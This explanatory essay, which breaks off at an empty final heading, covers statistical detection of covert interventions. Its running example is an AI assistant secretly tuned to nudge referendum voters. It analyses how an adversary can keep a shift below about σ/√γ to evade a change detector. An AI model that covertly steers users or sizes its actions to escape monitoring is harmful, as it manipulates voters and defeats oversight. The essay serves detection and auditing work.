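# Detecting a covert intervention and detecting its effect

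## How does detecting an intervention differ from detecting its effect?

An intervention is a deliberate act meant to change an outcome, such as a vote share, a price or the failure rate of a machine. When someone hides an intervention, others can still find out by discovering a trace of the act, such as a document, a payment or an odd pattern of behaviour, or by noticing that the outcome has changed. For example, a banned drug in a cyclist's blood is a trace of doping. A record time up a mountain may be an effect of it, but talent or a tailwind could also explain the speed. Statisticians, climate scientists and intelligence services have each worked on part of this problem, and they do not all mean the same thing by "detection".

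Suppose that before a referendum, somebody adjusts an AI assistant used by millions of people so that its answers lean slightly towards Yes. The assistant gives the Yes arguments first and at somewhat greater length, but never tells anybody how to vote. Ten million people vote. Two million of them ask the assistant about the referendum, and 3% of those switch from No to Yes because of what they read. Those 60,000 votes raise the Yes share by 0.6 percentage points.

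The numbers are invented, but the number of users is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that leading AI systems have 700 million or more weekly users. Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the pollster words the question, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026). Fewer people use it to decide how to vote. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that nearly 5% of British voters had done so before the local elections of May 2026. The three in a hundred is the least certain assumption. Many experiments show that talking to an AI system changes people's stated beliefs, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well this works outside the laboratory.

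Two chains of consequences start from the adjustment:

- adjustment → leaning answers, internal messages, log files (the trace)
- adjustment → leaning answers → changed votes → referendum result (the outcome)

The leaning answers are both evidence of the adjustment and the means by which it works. Few things besides the adjustment and the assistant's ordinary quirks shape those answers, whereas the election result has many other causes, including the economy, the campaigns, a scandal in the last week, and rain on polling day. Anyone with an account can also collect answers while the adjustment is in place, but the result is known only after the vote.

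### Four questions

An argument about whether somebody interfered in a vote usually mixes up four questions:

1. Was there an act?
2. Did the outcome move?
3. Did the act move the outcome?
4. Who acted?

Causal attribution means finding out whether the act changed the outcome and by how much, while actor attribution means finding out who carried out the act. Answering any one of the four questions can leave the others open, and sometimes even a clear finding answers none of them.

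A study of chatbots and Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election found a bias but did not show an intervention, which would require someone to have intended the bias. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a rights group, wrote profiles of five fictional voters, one for each party with a national list, and repeatedly asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini how each should vote. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90% of the tests with a detailed Tisza-aligned profile, while it recognised supporters of Fidesz, Tisza's main rival, far more consistently. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had engineered the imbalance, and they did not claim that it affected the election result. Tisza had risen quickly after 2024, so gaps in the training data could account for much of the imbalance.

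A Spanish audit raises the same doubt. Ferran Lalueza, Cristina Aced and Víctor Gil asked five assistants 61 questions in four languages, 1,220 queries in all, and each query asked outright for a party to vote for. The Socialist party, PSOE, came first on every platform, according to the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Can AI decide how I vote?*. If rival products share a lean, it more likely comes from the text they all learned from than from a decision at one company. That inference needs care, because three of the five assistants refused to recommend any party in more than 90% of cases, which leaves at most 24 recommendations each.

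An intervention can also change an outcome without appearing to. If the assistant's lean adds 0.6 points to the Yes share and rain in Yes-voting districts takes 0.6 points away, the result matches the polls exactly. The lean still had its full effect, but nobody looking at the total would suspect it.

### Detection and attribution in climate science

Climate scientists distinguish strictly between a change and its cause, and their definitions carry over well here. *Good Practice Guidance Paper on Detection and Attribution* (Hegerl, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues, 2010) was written for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It defines detection as demonstrating that the climate, or a system it affects, "has changed in some defined statistical sense without providing a reason for that change". Scientists count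 a change as detected when the system's internal variability would be unlikely to produce it by chance; the paper gives a probability below 10% as an example of "unlikely". Attribution means "evaluating the relative contributions of multiple causal factors to a change or event", with a stated level of statistical confidence.

By these definitions a pollster who shows that Yes finished further above the forecasts than chance would readily allow has detected a change and attributed nothing. The step from one to the other takes separate work. According to the IPCC's *What are Climate Change Detection and Attribution?* (2007), researchers must show that the change fits the response they expect from the suspected causes, and also that it does not fit plausible explanations which leave important ones out. (They do much of this by comparing patterns, or "fingerprints", across space and time.)

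Neither definition covers discovering the intervention itself. Climate science hardly needs a definition for that, since nobody conceals the burning of coal. Researchers have estimates of emissions and ask what effect they had. When an intervention is covert, the suspected cause is itself in doubt, so detecting it is a separate task that requires its own data and its own baseline for what is normal. The order of work can also differ. Hegerl and colleagues require a detected change, in the variable of interest or one closely tied to it, before attribution can begin. But an investigator who finds an email ordering the intervention has identified a cause before anyone has looked for an effect.

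### Hidden acts and hidden sponsors

Intelligence officers distinguish covert operations, which hide the actor, from clandestine operations, which hide the action, although everyday English blurs the two (Pasquale and Johnson, 2019, *Covert Action as an Intelligence Subcomponent of the Information Instrument*). American law follows this distinction, defining covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the government intends its own role to stay unacknowledged (Congressional Research Service, 2022, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*). The activity itself may be in full view. Defense Department doctrine describes a clandestine operation as one conducted to assure secrecy or concealment, and much of this is quiet intelligence collection. The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden could hardly have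 escaped notice in Abbottabad, but the clear traces of American involvement came from the helicopter that crashed there, as Pasquale and Johnson observe.

In this strict sense, a covert operator tries to hide who acted, and a clandestine operator tries to hide that anyone acted at all. An operator can do both, and everyday English uses "covert" for either kind of hiding. The everyday sense suits the leaning assistant. Everybody knows which company runs it, but the adjustment is hidden, and someone other than the company may have made it. The possible sources Erikson lists include an owner who promotes a party, advertisers, and foreign actors who plant material for the model to learn from. Outsiders need little skill to alter what an assistant tells people. Digital Trends reports that a BBC journalist spent about 20 minutes on a false blog post about how good he was at eating hot dogs, and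 that ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating parts of it within a day.

Researchers who study social media campaigns treat identifying the actor as a separate problem. *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* (Thiele, Milzner and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "the attribution problem" for identifying the principals, the people on whose behalf a network of accounts posts. Software can find accounts that repeatedly share the same content at the same moment. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026), this does not prove intent to manipulate or reveal the client, who has usually hired a contractor. For example, scientists found coordinated link-sharing in support of the German far-right party AfD but could not verify who was behind it. The institute's team proposes inferring the type of actor from a campaign's scale, how elaborate its content is and how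 carefully its operators disguise it. Heavy disguise, for instance, suggests an actor with much to lose. Such clues narrow the field of suspects but do not identify the actor. NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* treats attribution as the stage at which an actor has to answer for the operation, and knowing only the type of suspect is not enough for that.

### What an observer knows

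Whether or not an observer knows who intervened, they may have found a trace of the intervention, seen an outcome shift (a departure of the outcome from its normal behaviour), both, or neither.

| | Outcome shift seen | No outcome shift seen |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace found** | Somebody intervened and the outcome moved; whether the act moved it is still open. | Somebody intervened; the effect was nil, too small to see, or offset by something else. |
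| **No trace found** | The outcome moved for some reason; a hidden act is one candidate among many. | Either nobody intervened, or somebody did and neither kind of evidence reveals it. |

The table takes for granted that the trace is sound evidence of a deliberate act, which the Hungarian lean was not.

The case with both a trace and a shift is the easiest to misread, because the two findings seem to explain each other. If an instruction to favour Yes leaks and Yes wins unexpectedly, the instruction might account for only 0.6 points of a four-point surprise, or for none of it.

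The attribution gap is the range of outcome shifts that are large enough to notice but that nobody can trace to a cause with the available evidence. Sometimes it is unclear whether the outcome shifted at all. Bengio and colleagues point out that recorded cyberattacks could have risen because attackers use AI or because defenders have become better at spotting attacks.

A chatbot's answers could lean politically without visibly shifting an election result. In the last four days before the 2026 American midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with the memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party. The figures are preliminary, and the project measured answers, not votes. But a lean that goes one way for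 Democrats and the other way for Republicans would largely cancel out in a statewide total, whatever its effect on individual readers.

### The statistics in plain words

The baseline is how data behave when nobody intervenes, including their ordinary variation. An assistant's answers to the same question differ even if no one has tampered with it, so the Algorithms+Elections Project compared pairs of answers given with memory off before testing whether memory made any further difference. For a referendum, the baseline might be the final forecast and the usual size of forecasters' errors.

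The standard deviation measures ordinary variation and is roughly the typical distance of a value from the average. When values follow the bell-shaped normal (Gaussian) distribution, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. An intervention's leverage is the size of the shift it causes divided by the standard deviation. In the audit, memory moved the answers by 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side. If referendum forecasts miss with a standard deviation of 3 points, the imagined lean of 0.6 points is 0.2 standard deviations.

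A false alarm occurs when a test reports an intervention or a shift when there was none. A researcher who accepts the 10% threshold will raise a false alarm in about a tenth of the cases in which nothing has changed. The rate rises if people test only what already looks strange. The IPCC gives the example of a drought. The public asks about its causes because the weather was extreme, so the same weather records cannot fairly establish how unusual it was. People ask the same kind of question about referendums that end in an upset.

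Power is the probability that a test detects a real shift. It falls when the effect is small compared with ordinary variation, or when the analyst measures something the effect barely changes. With the numbers above, a test for a suspiciously high Yes share, set to a 10% false alarm rate, would flag about 14% of referendums with the lean and 10% of those without it, so an alarm is very weak evidence of the lean.

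The counterfactual is what the outcome would have been without the intervention. Unlike the baseline, which describes ordinary occasions, it is specific to this referendum, including its scandal and its rain. Nobody can observe it, because a country cannot hold the same referendum again with an honest assistant. The IPCC acknowledges a similar limit in climate science, where unequivocal attribution would require controlled experiments on the climate system that no one can run.

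One more measure makes it possible to compare the evidence in a trace with the evidence in an outcome. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which bears the names of two American mathematicians, expresses how easily an observer can tell data that come from one probability distribution from data that come from another. For each possible observation, take the probability of seeing it with the intervention, divide by the probability of seeing it without, and take the logarithm; then average over the data that the intervention produces. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ² whose averages lie δ apart, the logarithm for an observation x, counted from the old average, is (2xδ − δ²)/2σ². Under the intervention x averages δ, which leaves

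KL = δ² / 2σ²,

the shift squared over twice the variance. Halving a shift therefore cuts the evidence to a quarter.

For the imagined referendum, with its leverage of 0.2, the formula gives 0.02. If the assistant's lean were as slight as the one in the audit, 0.10 standard deviations, a single answer would give 0.005, so four independent answers would hold as much evidence as the entire vote. KL divergences add up over independent observations. The country votes only once, but a thousand independent answers would give 5, which corresponds to odds of roughly 150 to 1 in favour of a lean for an observer who started out undecided. This calculation overstates the auditor's evidence, however, because it assumes that the baseline is known. The researchers in the American audit could measure the baseline by switching the memory off, but nobody outside the company can switch off a lean built into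 the model.

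## How large must a shift be before outcome data reveal it?

A single referendum contains almost no evidence of the imagined lean, but the lean would show in the results if it affected enough referendums. A short calculation shows how many referendums that would take.

Suppose an analyst has n independent results, each counted as a departure from the final forecast, with standard deviation σ. Without an intervention they average zero, and an intervention adds δ to each. The average of n results is steadier than any one of them: its standard deviation is σ/√n. An analyst who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms and looks only for an excess of Yes (a one-sided test) sounds the alarm when the average lies more than 1.645σ/√n above zero, because a normally distributed quantity goes that far above its mean 5% of the time. With the intervention in place, the average scatters around δ instead. It will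 clear the alarm line 80% of the time if δ exceeds the line by 0.842σ/√n. Adding the two distances gives δ = 2.487σ/√n, or

n = 6.18 × (σ/δ)².

If 5% of the assistant's two million users switched to Yes, instead of the earlier 3%, the lean would move 100,000 votes, or 1 percentage point. With ordinary variation of 3 points, the analyst would need 6.18 × 9, or about 56, elections to detect it. The original lean of 0.6 points would require 155. A country that votes every four years would need more than two centuries to hold 56 elections, and the same lean would have to be present in every one.

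With data from only one vote, a lean would have to shift the result by 7.5 points for the analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

These figures are optimistic because they assume the analyst knows the baseline exactly. An analyst who must estimate it from elections held before the assistant existed is comparing two uncertain averages, which doubles the requirement to about 112 elections before the change and 112 after it.

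### Ten million votes, one observation

Even with ten million voters, the forecasts miss by 3 points because voters do not decide independently. A scandal in the last week moves many of them in the same direction, and a pollster's mistake affects the forecast for all of them. A larger electorate does not average out these shared causes. If every voter decided independently, as if by tossing a coin, the Yes share would have a standard deviation of 50/√10,000,000, or 0.016 points, and a 1-point lean would be easy to detect.

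A randomised experiment gets rid of the shared causes. Suppose somebody assigns voters at random to a leaning or an honest version of the assistant and then compares the two groups, or arms. Both arms live through the same scandal and the same rain, so these drop out of the difference between them. What remains is the variation between individuals. For a Yes-or-No vote with even odds, this has a standard deviation of 50 points, far more than the 3 points for whole elections, but individuals are plentiful. Because the averages of both arms vary, the rule acquires a factor of two:

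people per arm = 2 × 6.18 × (50/1)² ≈ 31,000.

So an experiment on 62,000 people can detect the same 1-point shift that outsiders would need 56 elections to detect. The company could use fewer people by including only those who ask the assistant about the referendum, because the other four-fifths of the electorate dilute the effect. Among those who ask, the lean shifts the vote by 5 points, which an experiment with about 1,240 people per arm can detect.

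Ballots are secret, so the company would have to rely on users' reports of how they voted, which may be inaccurate. It could avoid this by randomising electoral districts instead of people, serving the leaning answers in some districts and honest answers in others. If district results scatter by 3 points around the national swing, the rule gives 112 districts per arm, though a real experiment would need more because neighbouring districts tend to swing together. The outcome data would be the official results, which anyone can download, but repeating the comparison would also require the list of districts that received the leaning answers.

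Whoever controls exposure has a list of who was assigned to it, and can therefore measure an effect that outsiders with the same outcome data cannot detect.

### When a million people are too few

Experimenters who control exposure may still be unable to measure its effect precisely enough to be useful. Online advertisers have long been able to choose at random who sees a campaign, and some can link exposure to each person's later purchases. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 such field experiments, costing $2.8 million in total, with large American retailers and brokerages. Although most reached millions of customers, the median confidence interval for the return on investment, the profit from the ads as a percentage of their cost, was over 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide could run from a 50% loss to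 a 50% profit.

*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), an earlier draft by Lewis and Rao, analyzes campaigns that all ran with Yahoo, a large web publisher. The outcome was retail sales, mostly in physical shops, in 19 experiments and new accounts at financial firms in the other six. The draft uses the retailers' median figures to construct a typical campaign that costs 14 cents per person. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, the ads must raise sales by 35 cents per person to return 25%. Customers spend $7 on average during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. The 35-cent increase is therefore 0.0047 standard deviations.

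By the rule above, detecting an effect of that size takes about 570,000 people in each group. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment would detect it about 95% of the time with a million people per group and 26% of the time with 100,000.

That only shows whether the ads had any effect, but a retailer also wants to know whether they were profitable. Breaking even takes 28 cents of extra sales per person, so a 25% return differs from breaking even by only 7 cents per person. Because that is a fifth of the full effect, the experiment must be 25 times larger, with about 14 million people per group. Twelve of the 25 real experiments had at best about a one-in-four chance of distinguishing a 50% return from breaking even, and only three could do so reliably. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the most powerful experiment would have had to be seven times larger.

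Advertisers who do not randomise find it harder to measure an ad's effect. In another of the draft's examples, an ad costs half a cent to show and a sale brings $30 in profit, so the ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. But advertisers choose their audiences, and if the people who saw the ad were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, a plain comparison with everyone else would show a difference about 600 times as large as the ad's real effect. An outsider who compares users of the leaning assistant with non-users has the same problem, because the two groups differ in age, education and other traits that affect how people vote.

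The experiments date from 2007 to 2011, and Lewis and Rao caution that their results need not hold for small firms or new products. The ratio of effect to noise also depends on the intervention. In the imagined referendum, the lean moves its users by 5 points and the standard deviation is 50, so the effect is 0.1 standard deviations. That is about 20 times the ratio for the typical ad. If the lean were as weak as an ad, even the company would need more than a million users to learn whether it worked.

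### Watching for a change

The figure of 56 elections assumes that the analyst fixes the number in advance and checks the total once. The analyst can usually decide sooner by checking after every election. In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, the analyst adds up the log-likelihood ratio of each result, the quantity whose average is the KL divergence, and stops as soon as the sum crosses an upper or lower threshold. When results are independent, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in their survey *Beyond boundaries*. For the 1-point lean and the error rates above, the average falls to about 34 elections.

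Wald's test compares no bias with a bias present from the start. But someone who monitors an outcome for years usually needs to detect a change that may happen later, at an unknown time. The standard method for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in the 1950s.

Take a weekly poll of support for Yes. Suppose that its readings scatter around the baseline with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently from week to week, until the lean begins and adds 1 point. (Real polls drift, so neighbouring readings resemble each other and hold less evidence than this assumes.) Each week the analyst takes three steps:

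1. Turn the reading into a score, using the same logarithm as in Wald's test. A reading x points above the baseline scores (2x − 1)/18.
2. Add the score to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Sound the alarm if the sum has reached a threshold chosen beforehand.

Readings of +2, −1, +4 and +5 score 0.17, −0.17, 0.39 and 0.50, so the sum goes to 0.17, back to 0, then to 0.39 and 0.89. Before the lean begins, the average score is −1/18 and the sum keeps falling back to zero. Once it begins, the average rises to +1/18 and the sum tends to climb. Without the resets to zero, years of readings with no lean would build up a large negative sum, which later scores would have to cancel before anyone noticed the lean.

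A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait for a real one. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied how good this trade can be. In his formulation the analyst chooses γ, the shortest acceptable average time between false alarms, and then tries to minimise the average delay in the worst case, when the change arrives at the least convenient moment after the least helpful data. CUSUM turned out to be the best possible rule for this problem. As γ becomes large, its delay approaches

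delay ≈ ln γ / KL,

where KL is the divergence of the data after the change from the data before it.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which studies how to detect when a language model begins to make things up, explains the formula as a budget. Each observation after the change supplies KL units of evidence on average, and the analyst must collect ln γ units before sounding the alarm. The signal in that study supplies about 3.5 units per token (a word or piece of a word), so detection can take as little as a token or two. Each weekly poll supplies 1/18 of a unit.

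If the analyst accepts one false alarm in a thousand weeks, the formula gives a delay of 124 weeks. This overstates the wait for so small a shift, and a finer approximation gives about 56 weeks. Under both, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 41 weeks to the delay. The analyst can therefore make false alarms extremely rare and still detect a shift of fixed size within a few years, though even a correct alarm would not identify the cause.

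### An adversary who adapts to the detector

Lorden's result takes the size of the shift as given, but a covert actor can choose it. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an adversary who knows γ and makes the shift smaller as γ grows. The paper calls the adversary covert if the shortest achievable detection delay is of the same order as γ, so that real alarms come hardly sooner than false ones.

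The result depends on the product γ × KL, which is roughly the evidence that accumulates during one false-alarm interval. For normally distributed data there are three cases as γ increases:

- If the product grows without limit, the delay is about ln(γ × KL)/KL, which is much shorter than γ. The adversary is not covert.
- If the product settles at a positive constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ.
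- If the product shrinks to zero, the delay approaches γ itself.

Shifting the average by δ in data with standard deviation σ gives a KL divergence of δ²/2σ², so the adversary stays covert by keeping the shift at most on the order of σ/√γ, where γ is the time between false alarms. An adversary who changes the spread of the data instead of the average must keep the added variance at most on the order of 1/√γ of the original variance. Quadrupling the time between false alarms only halves the largest covert shift.

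Ramtin and colleagues assume independent observations, an adversary who picks one altered distribution and stays with it, and an altered distribution that approaches the ordinary one as γ grows. They also assume that the running sum's overshoot of its boundaries vanishes in the limit, which they prove for normal and exponential data. Some of their assumptions make detection easier, because the detector uses the exact baseline and is tuned to the shift the adversary has chosen. A real analyst would have to guess the size of the shift and would usually wait longer to detect it.

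A smaller shift goes undetected for longer but does less damage each week, so the adversary has to balance the two. Ramtin and colleagues define total damage as the detection delay multiplied by a function of the KL divergence. If this function is the divergence raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1, and the divergences in the two directions keep a fixed ratio, the greatest possible damage grows as γ^(1−ρ). The adversary achieves this by holding γ × KL roughly constant. For a shift in the mean of normally distributed data, the natural choice is ρ = ½, because damage is then proportional to the shift added up over all the readings before the alarm, and the greatest possible damage grows as √γ.

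Their approximations make it possible to work out an example with one false alarm per thousand readings:

| Shift in each reading (standard deviations) | Average delay (readings) | Total shift before the alarm (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 56 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 243 | 24 |
| 0.03 | 578 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 819 | 8 |

The total is largest for a shift of about 0.1 standard deviations. Larger shifts trigger the alarm too soon, while smaller ones delay it but add too little per reading to make up the difference. With a shift of 0.01 standard deviations, the alarm sounds after 819 readings on average, compared with 1,000 when nobody intervenes, so an alarm is very weak evidence of an intervention that small.

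The square root also follows from the sample-size rule. Over n readings, the shift that an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.487σ/√n per reading, or 2.487σ√n in total. With a hundred times as many readings, an adversary can therefore cause ten times the total shift at the same risk of detection, but only by shifting each reading a tenth as much.

That helps only if the outcome accumulates. An employee who skims a little from each day's takings keeps the total. Support in a weekly poll does not accumulate in this way, because a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 243 polls still adds only 0.3 points on the day of the vote. Someone who wants to swing a single referendum has little reason to keep the shift in the result that small, because the analyst will have only one result to test, and a shift of 3 points would escape the 5% test about three times in four.

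## Why can a shift be plain while its cause stays unknown?

An alarm from a CUSUM or any other test is evidence only against ordinary variation. Analysts usually report the result as a p-value, the probability that ordinary variation alone would produce a departure at least as large as the one observed. A p-value of one in a million all but rules out chance, but it doesn't show what caused the shift, because a scandal last week can produce the same p-value as a hidden intervention.

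If an analyst believes, before looking at the data, that somebody intervenes in 2% of votes, then they expect 200 interventions in 10,000 votes. Assume an intervention produces a break as large as the observed one 80% of the time, and that without one, other real causes produce such a break 5% of the time. Then 160 of the 200 votes with an intervention show the break, and so do 490 of the 9,800 without. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that somebody intervened, given such a break, is 160 out of 650, or about 25%.

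A smaller p-value hardly changes this. If chance alone also produced such a break in one vote in twenty, the probability would be about 14%. With a p-value of one in a thousand, it would be 24%, and no p-value can raise it above 25%. To reach 50%, the analyst would have to show that other real causes produce such a break in less than 1.6% of votes, and to reach 95%, in fewer than one vote in a thousand. That requires knowledge of those causes, which a longer record of the outcome may not provide.

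Courts have faced this problem in hospital murder cases. Suspicion that a nurse or doctor has murdered patients often begins with an unexpected series of events, such as an unusual number of deaths, according to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report from the Royal Statistical Society (RSS). Even if chance explains the deaths poorly, they may be due to sicker patients or a reorganised ward. The deaths may also be the only sign of a crime.

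### The July 2024 break on X

On 13 July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally. Shortly afterwards, Elon Musk endorsed Trump on X, which Musk owns, and engagement with Musk's account jumped. Graham and Andrejevic (2024), two media researchers in Australia, compared his account with those of other prominent political figures from January to late October 2024. The last column below shows Musk's growth divided by that of the other accounts.

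| | Musk's account | Other accounts | Musk relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

Iyer (2024) explains in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that the researchers located the break with a CUSUM. They also studied 56,184 posts from five Republican-leaning and five Democratic-leaning accounts and found a break on 14 July in every type of engagement, so something clearly changed in mid-July.

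Someone at X may have adjusted the ranking to favour Musk. But readers also had an obvious reason to look at his posts, since he had just endorsed a candidate who had survived a shooting. The ranking promotes posts that people engage with, so it may also have amplified the surge without anyone changing it. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the preprint, told Iyer that the data could not settle whether the boost was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm". The preprint's wording is cautious, and the passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers Claim to Pinpoint Exact Date* describes a pattern that "may indicate an algorithmic shift". Yet according to Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, the preprint, which had not been peer reviewed, never mentions the assassination attempt.

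A prior of 2% would be too low in this case, because Graham and Andrejevic recall reports that in 2023 Musk had about 80 engineers boost his posts after a Super Bowl post by President Biden outperformed his own. But given the news that day, 5% would also be much too low for the chance that other causes would produce such a break. If the news would have produced it about as reliably as a deliberate boost, the break is no evidence either way, and someone who began at 30% should stay there. Musk's lead over the other accounts is better evidence than the break, but it is still weak because he, unlike their owners, had made news himself.

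Reposts per view rose by about 42% for Musk and about 60% for the other accounts. Ranking a post higher shows it to more people, but does not by itself make each of them more willing to share it. Unless the ranking also became better at finding readers willing to share, part of the change must have come from the readers.

The source code might have revealed an adjustment directly. X has published part of its recommendation code, but Pixel Envy, writing in late 2024, found no public changes to it since July 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the next major update, in 2025, added 65,319 lines in a single batch. The public history therefore does not show what X was running in July 2024. Bekavac and Mayer also found 13 places where the published code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. Even if X released everything, outsiders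 could not confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

The cause of a shift like this one can be hard to identify for four reasons. Other events may coincide with the suspected intervention, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, it may have reached everyone, and there may be only one case to study.

On 13 July, anyone at X who wanted to help Trump had the strongest motive to act, and the public had the strongest reason to read Musk's posts. Such coincidences are common, because whatever prompts someone to intervene tends to affect the outcome as well. Finer data on timing would help only if the adjustment and the news were hours or days apart.

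### The missing counterfactual

Graham and Andrejevic used difference-in-differences to estimate what would have happened to Musk's account without a boost. This method subtracts the change in the other accounts' view counts from the change in Musk's over the same period. The result is the effect of the intervention, provided that all the accounts would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

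By this method, Musk's posts gained an average of about 6.4 million views beyond the rise in the other accounts. Iyer equates that gain with the 138% increase, which implies that a typical post had about 4.6 million views before the break. But large accounts may grow in proportion to their size. If Musk's views had kept pace with the 57% growth elsewhere, they would have risen by about 2.6 million with no special treatment, leaving about 3.8 million to explain. Both calculations use the same data and differ only in what they assume would have happened to Musk's views that summer without special treatment.

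The choice of comparison accounts matters for the same reason. After the break, the Republican-leaning accounts gained 952,300 more views than the Democratic-leaning ones, although reposts showed no significant partisan difference. Pixel Envy points out that the five Democratic accounts all belonged to lawmakers or political leaders, while the Republican ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr. Commentators might well gain more readers than lawmakers from a week of dramatic news, however the platform ranked posts.

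For a referendum, an analyst can build a counterfactual from polls, past votes and the state of the economy. Its error will be about as large as a forecast's, which is 3 points in the running example, three times the 1-point lean. In a chaotic system, where tiny disturbances grow into large ones, even a nearly perfect model would eventually fail to predict what would otherwise have happened.

### When an intervention reaches everyone

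A comparison group is useful only if the intervention did not affect it. All ten partisan accounts on X showed the break. If X changed the ranking for everybody, the change also affected the comparison accounts, and subtracting their growth removes part of the effect. An assistant with a built-in lean creates the same problem, because every user gets answers with that lean and only non-users are left for comparison.

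Advertising data show how badly such a comparison can go wrong. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 large experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. Facebook randomly assigned people to a test group, which could see the ad, or a control group, which could not. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw it. Comparing the two groups gives the ad's lift, which is the increase in purchases, page views or other actions among people who saw the ad, as a percentage of what they would have done without it.

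The researchers then put the control groups aside and tried to recover the lift by comparing people in the test group who had seen the ad with people who had not. An advertiser who never ran an experiment would have to do the same. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features of each user, including age, interests and past purchases, in two ways. Matching sorts people by their estimated probability of seeing the ad and compares those with similar probabilities. Double machine learning predicts both exposure and purchases from the features, then looks for a relationship in what the predictions leave unexplained. The median lifts were:

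| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Sampling noise cannot explain these gaps. The median experiment had over seven million users, and double machine learning produced a significantly different estimate from the experiment about three-quarters of the time. This held even where the experiment found no significant effect. An analyst without the control group would have seen a convincing effect and reported it as several times its true size.

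Both methods usually came closer to the truth than a raw comparison did, but they were limited by the data. People who spend more time online are more likely to see an ad and also more likely to buy, and Facebook's auctions pick out likely buyers using details that the company does not store for later analysis. Errors were larger in campaigns that reached a larger share of the test group, probably because few unexposed people remained to compare. In an earlier study that Gordon and colleagues mention, the campaign reached 95% of American traffic, so the researchers had to use people abroad as the comparison group.

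The errors might be smaller for a leaning assistant, since no auction decides who sees its answers. But its users still differ from non-users, and an outsider would know far less about either group than Facebook knew about its users. Researchers can sometimes make a better comparison. For example, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compares ranked and chronological Twitter feeds collected from the same people at the same time.

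### A single case

Economists often study a policy that only one state or country has adopted. A common approach is the synthetic control method, which builds a weighted average of other places that closely followed the treated place before the policy began. The gap that opens up afterwards is the estimated effect. To judge whether the gap is unusually large, they run a placebo test:

1. Repeat the whole procedure for each comparison place, pretending that it had adopted the policy.
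2. Rank all the gaps from largest to smallest, including the real one.
3. Divide the rank of the real gap by the number of places.

*Synthetic Regressing Control* (2023) gives the p-value as rank/(J + 1) for one treated unit and J comparison units. The smallest possible rank is 1, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/(J + 1).

Suppose a company served leaning answers in one region out of ten. A placebo test ranks that region against the other nine, so the smallest possible p-value is 10%, even if the Yes share there rose by 20 points. Reaching 5% takes 19 comparison regions, and reaching 1% takes 99. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) points out that a test can never detect an effect if its significance threshold is below this minimum. Analysts commonly drop comparison units that fit poorly, which raises the minimum. Some analysts leave the treated unit out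 of the ranking, which makes a p-value of zero possible. But if there is no effect and every unit is equally likely to rank first, they will still get a p-value of zero with probability 1/(J + 1), where J is the number of comparison units.

A placebo test comparing Musk's account with ten others could give a p-value no lower than 1/11, or about 9%, however many posts the accounts made. Tens of thousands of posts can establish the date of a break with great confidence, but they come from a handful of accounts exposed to the same news, much as ten million voters are exposed to the same campaign. When a lean covers a whole country and there is no other country to compare it with, J, the number of comparison units, is zero, and the lowest possible p-value is 100%.

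Even ranking first would not be enough to show a causal effect. According to *Distributional synthetic controls* (2020), a significant difference after the intervention is necessary for a causal effect but not sufficient, because the synthetic unit may have matched the real one poorly before the intervention. Musk has more than 200 million followers, and before the break his posts already averaged 4.43 million more views than those of the other accounts. A weighted average of much smaller accounts could not have reproduced his earlier view counts.

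### Did the lean win the referendum?

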